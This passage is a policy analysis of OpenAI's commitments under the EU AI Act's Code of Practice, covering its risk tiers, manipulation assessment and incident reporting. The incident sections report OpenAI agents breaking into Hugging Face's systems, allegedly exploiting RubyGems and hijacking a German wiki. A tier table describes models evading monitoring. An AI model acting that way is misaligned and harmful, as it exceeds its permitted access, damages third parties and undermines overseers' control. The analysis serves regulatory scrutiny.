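Meta was still absent, and there is no evidence that it had signed by early December. In July 2026 it did sign a different EU code, on marking and labelling AI-generated content, according to PPC Land's *Meta faces 3% turnover fines in 5 days* (2026). Meta is therefore willing to sign an EU code on AI, although it again warned about added regulatory complexity.

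Meta's newest model has raised the question of what the Act requires of the company outside the Code. In October 2026 Meta released Muse Wonder, which it says matches ChatGPT and Claude on coding and professional work. It did not say whether it would publish the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. *Meta says its new Muse model has reached the AI frontier* (Constantin, 2026) argues that Meta's obligations under the Act depend on whether it does, because genuinely open models are exempt from some of the documentation. Publishing the weights would probably make less difference than that, because the exemption does not cover the copyright policy and does not apply at all to models with systemic risk, which a model at this level very likely has.

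### Did American companies have a choice?

The US government opposed the Code before and after its publication. *US government strongly criticizes EU code of practice for AI models* (Bertuzzi and Whitford, 2025) reports that in April 2025 the US mission to the EU wrote to the Commission and several European governments, urging them not to adopt the draft as it stood. In the letter, the mission called the draft excessively burdensome, according to The Star's *US pressures Europe to ditch AI rulebook* (2025). OpenAI committed to the final version less than three months after the US government objected to the draft.

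On 30 July, as Google announced that it would sign, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios claimed that leading US companies were being forced to sign to get access to the European market. He called this "unfortunate", but a former EU policymaker strongly disputed his account, according to *Forcing AI companies to sign EU AI code is 'unfortunate'* (Bertuzzi, 2025).

Companies faced some pressure to sign, since those outside the Code can expect more questions from the AI Office. But the AI Act, not the Code, sets the conditions for selling models in the EU, and Meta has kept launching products there without signing. The Commission confirmed on 30 November 2026 that Meta had informed it of the coming EU release of its Muse AI agent, according to *Έτοιμη να αποδεχθεί τις δεσμεύσεις της Meta η Κομισιόν*, Κωστάκη's (2026) report for the Cyprus News Agency.

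## What has the signature required of OpenAI since?

In July 2025, OpenAI presented the Code as reinforcing safety measures it already had. This was largely accurate for tests of dangerous capabilities, and OpenAI has since copied its own thresholds into the document it publishes for regulators. Reporting to an outside authority required more change. The signature also committed OpenAI to assessing harmful manipulation, which is close to a risk the company had stopped tracking three months earlier.

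### How much did OpenAI already do?

In 2025, researchers began comparing companies' published policies with the Code's safety chapter. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice*, by Stelling, Yang and colleagues, lists the measures for which they found fewer than three relevant quotations. This method is good for identifying measures with little precedent in the industry. It gives weaker evidence about a single company, because a relevant quotation may commit the company to less than the measure requires, and the company may not follow its own policy.

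The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for stricter AI rules, published a more useful comparison for judging OpenAI in November 2025. It put the Code's measures on governance and transparency next to OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025, and found a counterpart for most of them:

- **Release decisions.** Under the Code, a company must base these on whether the risks are acceptable. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends whether the safeguards are good enough, and the company's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation.
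- **Oversight.** The Code requires a board committee or other independent body to oversee risk management. OpenAI's board has a Safety and Security Committee that can reverse a decision.
- **Audit.** The Code requires someone, such as a head of internal audit, to check that the company's risk processes are adequate. OpenAI's framework provides for independent audits, but only of security controls for its more capable models.

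By this measure, OpenAI was much closer to the Code than xAI, which signed the same chapter. The institute found no oversight body or audit function in xAI's policy.

OpenAI's main gap was in what it had to tell outsiders. The institute found no written requirement for OpenAI to notify any external body if testing showed that a model exceeded its threshold for unacceptable risk. Google DeepMind had committed to sharing information with governments when a model reached one of its critical capability levels, and Anthropic had committed to notifying the US government when a model needed stronger protections. OpenAI promised to publish summaries of its tests and of its reasons for releasing a model. These are useful, but the company decides what to include.

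The Code limits that discretion because OpenAI must now justify its releases to the AI Office. OpenAI must also keep its records for at least ten years and hand them over on request. These requirements added to its existing policy, even if the underlying tests stayed the same.

### The Frontier Governance Framework

On 28 May 2026, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, the document that shows most clearly how the company interprets its commitments. It is both the safety framework that California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires and the public summary of the Safety and Security Framework that OpenAI must provide to the AI Office under the EU Code.

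OpenAI published the summary of its Framework almost ten months after the legal duties began to apply. The summary wasn't late, because the Code requires one only where necessary and sets no date for it. The Code does set a deadline of five business days for sending the full Framework to the AI Office. OpenAI doesn't say in the summary when it sent the full version, so outsiders can't check whether it met that deadline.

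The new framework covers risks of severe harm, including the risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion in property damage or losses, in a single incident. These figures closely follow the definition of catastrophic risk in California's law, and the Code has no equivalent. On paper, the new framework covers much smaller disasters than OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which sets the bar for severe harm at thousands of deaths or grave injuries or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

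It is hard to see what difference this makes in practice, because OpenAI assesses models against risk tiers based on capabilities rather than on a number of deaths. In shortened form, the tiers are:

| Risk | Tier 1 | Tier 2 | Tier 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | Helps about as much as public resources, or assists attacks that use known methods | Automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of relevant vulnerabilities | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plans and carries out novel attacks |
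| Biological and chemical threats | Gives little advantage over public information, or minor help to experts | Enables people with basic technical training to create known threats | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the engineering of a biological threat without human help |
| Loss of control | Completes complex tasks below expert level; deceives only in narrow, heavily prompted tests | Works at about expert level and reliably evades many kinds of monitoring | Outperforms the best experts on most complex projects; monitoring cannot reliably rule out that it is evading control |

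For cyber offence and for biological and chemical threats, the second and third tiers repeat the "High" and "Critical" thresholds of the Preparedness Framework almost word for word. This overlap is the best evidence for OpenAI's claim that the Code fits what it already did. But OpenAI calls most of the loss-of-control tiers exploratory. It has no specific thresholds for nuclear or radiological weapons, and says nobody can study these weapons fully without classified information.

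Before release, OpenAI runs automated tests that can help show a model hasn't reached a new tier. If they don't show this, it looks at further evidence, such as experts' attempts to draw out dangerous behaviour, and then makes what it calls a holistic judgement. It says it has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold only because it couldn't show otherwise. But no tier automatically keeps a model off the market. OpenAI weighs the tier against its safeguards and holds the model back only if the remaining risk is unacceptable.

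OpenAI (2026) wrote in its announcement of the document that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach, including where it goes beyond the law. The new framework applies parts of that approach to specific legal duties. It covers models that meet legal definitions based partly on training compute, whereas the Preparedness Framework doesn't depend on any legal compute threshold.

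Most of the new commitments are procedural. For its most capable models, OpenAI will decide at least every six months whether to update the report it must submit to the AI Office. It will review the framework at least once a year, and if it finds that it hasn't followed the Code, it will draw up a plan to correct this. It will publish material changes, with its reasons, within 30 days. The board of OpenAI Ireland Limited, the legal provider of OpenAI's models in the EU and a subsidiary of the company, oversees all this for EU purposes. These commitments give the AI Office something definite to check, which the risk tiers probably don't.

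### Harmful manipulation

Manipulation is a better test of OpenAI's claim than biology or cyberattacks, because OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion in its Preparedness Framework three months before it agreed to sign a Code that requires it to assess harmful manipulation. The first version of the framework, in 2023, treated persuasion as one of four tracked risks. The April 2025 revision dropped it, leaving three: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI that can improve itself. OpenAI said it would deal with persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

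The 2026 framework lists harmful manipulation as one of four risks. OpenAI describes it as the strategic distortion of human behaviour, for instance through influence operations or election interference. It is the only one of the four for which the framework has no tiers. OpenAI calls its approach to this risk "exploratory" and says it currently estimates the probability and severity of harm for the other three.

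Its reason is that manipulation is a new field of risk assessment, and that many of the dangers are easier to deal with by monitoring a model after release than by testing it beforehand. This reasoning has some merit. Suppose someone uses ChatGPT to write posts for a thousand fake accounts before an election. Each post might be an ordinary political opinion that any model should be able to write. The harm comes from the number of accounts and the coordination between them, and OpenAI can see signs of that in how customers use its service but not in a laboratory test.

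Under the Code, a company must judge the risk acceptable before it releases a model. Monitoring after release can't inform that first decision, but data from earlier models can. Researchers can also measure some relevant abilities in advance. For example, they can ask people for their views on a subject, have some talk to a model about it and others read a text by a human author, and compare how far each group's views shift. Such an experiment would show whether a new model is much more persuasive than the last one, though it wouldn't predict the model's effect on an election campaign.

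The missing tiers are also a problem, because the Code requires measurable tiers for all four risks. The full Framework may contain more than the summary, but OpenAI says that it is "in the early stages" of developing an approach, so the AI Office is unlikely to have a finished set of tiers. For this risk, the Code required OpenAI to resume a kind of assessment it had just removed from its main safety policy, and ten months after signing, OpenAI had only partly done so.

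### Reporting the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. The break-in tested OpenAI's promises on incident reporting shortly before the Commission gained its enforcement powers.

On 31 July, Commission officials told reporters that OpenAI had informed the Commission privately before going public, as had Anthropic, which had disclosed similar incidents (Foo, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*). Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of the matter from a company blog post (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*).

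The Commission's version is better supported. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, also says that OpenAI disclosed the incident to the AI Office, and argues that the Act required it to. Benifei may have been describing how Parliament found out. Reports under the Code go to the AI Office, which doesn't have to pass them on to members of Parliament, so both statements could be true.

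The officials' statements don't show whether OpenAI reported quickly enough. The Code allows five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, the category that fits best. The officials gave no date for OpenAI's first notice, and "before publication" could mean a week or an hour before.

OpenAI's record on other incidents is more mixed. In September, outside security researchers revealed that OpenAI agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, in May. The researchers believed the agents had tried to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI said the agents had carried out harmless tasks and retrieved public information, and that it couldn't confirm the more serious allegation. A Commission spokesperson confirmed that the AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with OpenAI but had received no formal report, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*.

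That disagreement matters because the duty covers only "serious" incidents, and Euractiv notes that the Act doesn't make entirely clear how serious an incident has to be. Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, says the Act required the missing report, but that is too strong a claim for the public facts to support. If OpenAI's account is right, there may have been nothing to report, although a company that decides for itself what counts as serious has an obvious reason to read the word narrowly.

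News reports also conflict on whether OpenAI reported an incident in which its agents took over a German-language website. Euractiv wrote on 18 September that it had not. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* cites the Commission as saying that it had. OpenAI may have filed its report late, or the two outlets may mean different kinds of notice.

In the same week as the RubyGems dispute, OpenAI disclosed further cases of unexpected model behaviour and announced an internal framework for reporting incidents faster. By announcing the framework, OpenAI acknowledged that its existing process needed work.

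### The AI Office's questions

Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand documents, evaluate models, order companies to reduce risks, impose fines, and have models taken off the EU market. Asked about the OpenAI incidents on 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" and mentioned recall as an option in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

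Its staff is small for these tasks. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the evaluation unit had 36 people when the powers took effect. The Code's drafters had called for an AI safety unit of 100. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an open letter in which several civil society groups and researchers argued that the most demanding duties still rest on what companies declare about themselves, and that the EU must learn to verify it. For example, a small team would have to check OpenAI's tiers and "holistic" judgements.

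The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) puts the number of recipients at more than 30, in the United States, Europe and Asia. The Commission didn't name them at the time.

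The requests required more than 30 companies to explain how they comply with EU copyright rules, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Some developers of the most advanced models also had to answer safety questions about how they keep people, or an AI, from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor a model's use after release. The last question bears directly on OpenAI's preference for using monitoring to address manipulation. A company that fails to reply gets another request and then risks a fine.

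In October, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, confirmed in an interview that the companies asked for information included OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese firms, according to Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found these insufficient, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026).

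By November, the press was reporting that the Commission had put more specific questions to both companies. According to Uuk, a Commission spokesperson said it had asked how many incidents there had been, where they affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices in response. The Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

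OpenAI still received formal questions, although the Commission had promised signatories a lighter administrative burden. Any company whose agents had broken into another firm's systems could expect such questions, so it would be unfair to blame the Code. Virkkunen said in August that some providers received no request because the Commission had been in close dialogue with them for months, so cooperation can apparently still save a company some work.

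### Does the Act cover a model still in testing?

The hardest question is whether OpenAI had any legal duty to the EU over the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI said the model chiefly responsible was an internal research model it had never released. On one reading, set out by The Next Web, the duties in Article 55 begin only when a company places a model on the market. The Act also exempts research.

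The Commission reads the law more broadly. It told Soares that the duty to assess and mitigate systemic risks runs "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told her there is no clear consensus, because the Act is product legislation and relies on concepts such as "placing on the market", which are hard to apply when an unreleased model damages a real system.

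OpenAI's signature might help the Commission here. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, suggested to Soares that regulators examine whether companies are keeping their commitments under the Code, which include reassessing risks after a serious incident. OpenAI accepts in its own framework that its risk processes apply "in some cases" to models it uses only internally, where the danger is that a model gets around human oversight. But the Code is a way to show compliance with the Act, so if a court decided that the Act doesn't cover such a model, a breach of the Code would be a weak basis for a fine.

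No authority has made a finding against OpenAI. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report of 4 December 2026 that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January. People familiar with the plans said the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research, despite the exemption. The Commission confirmed only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.
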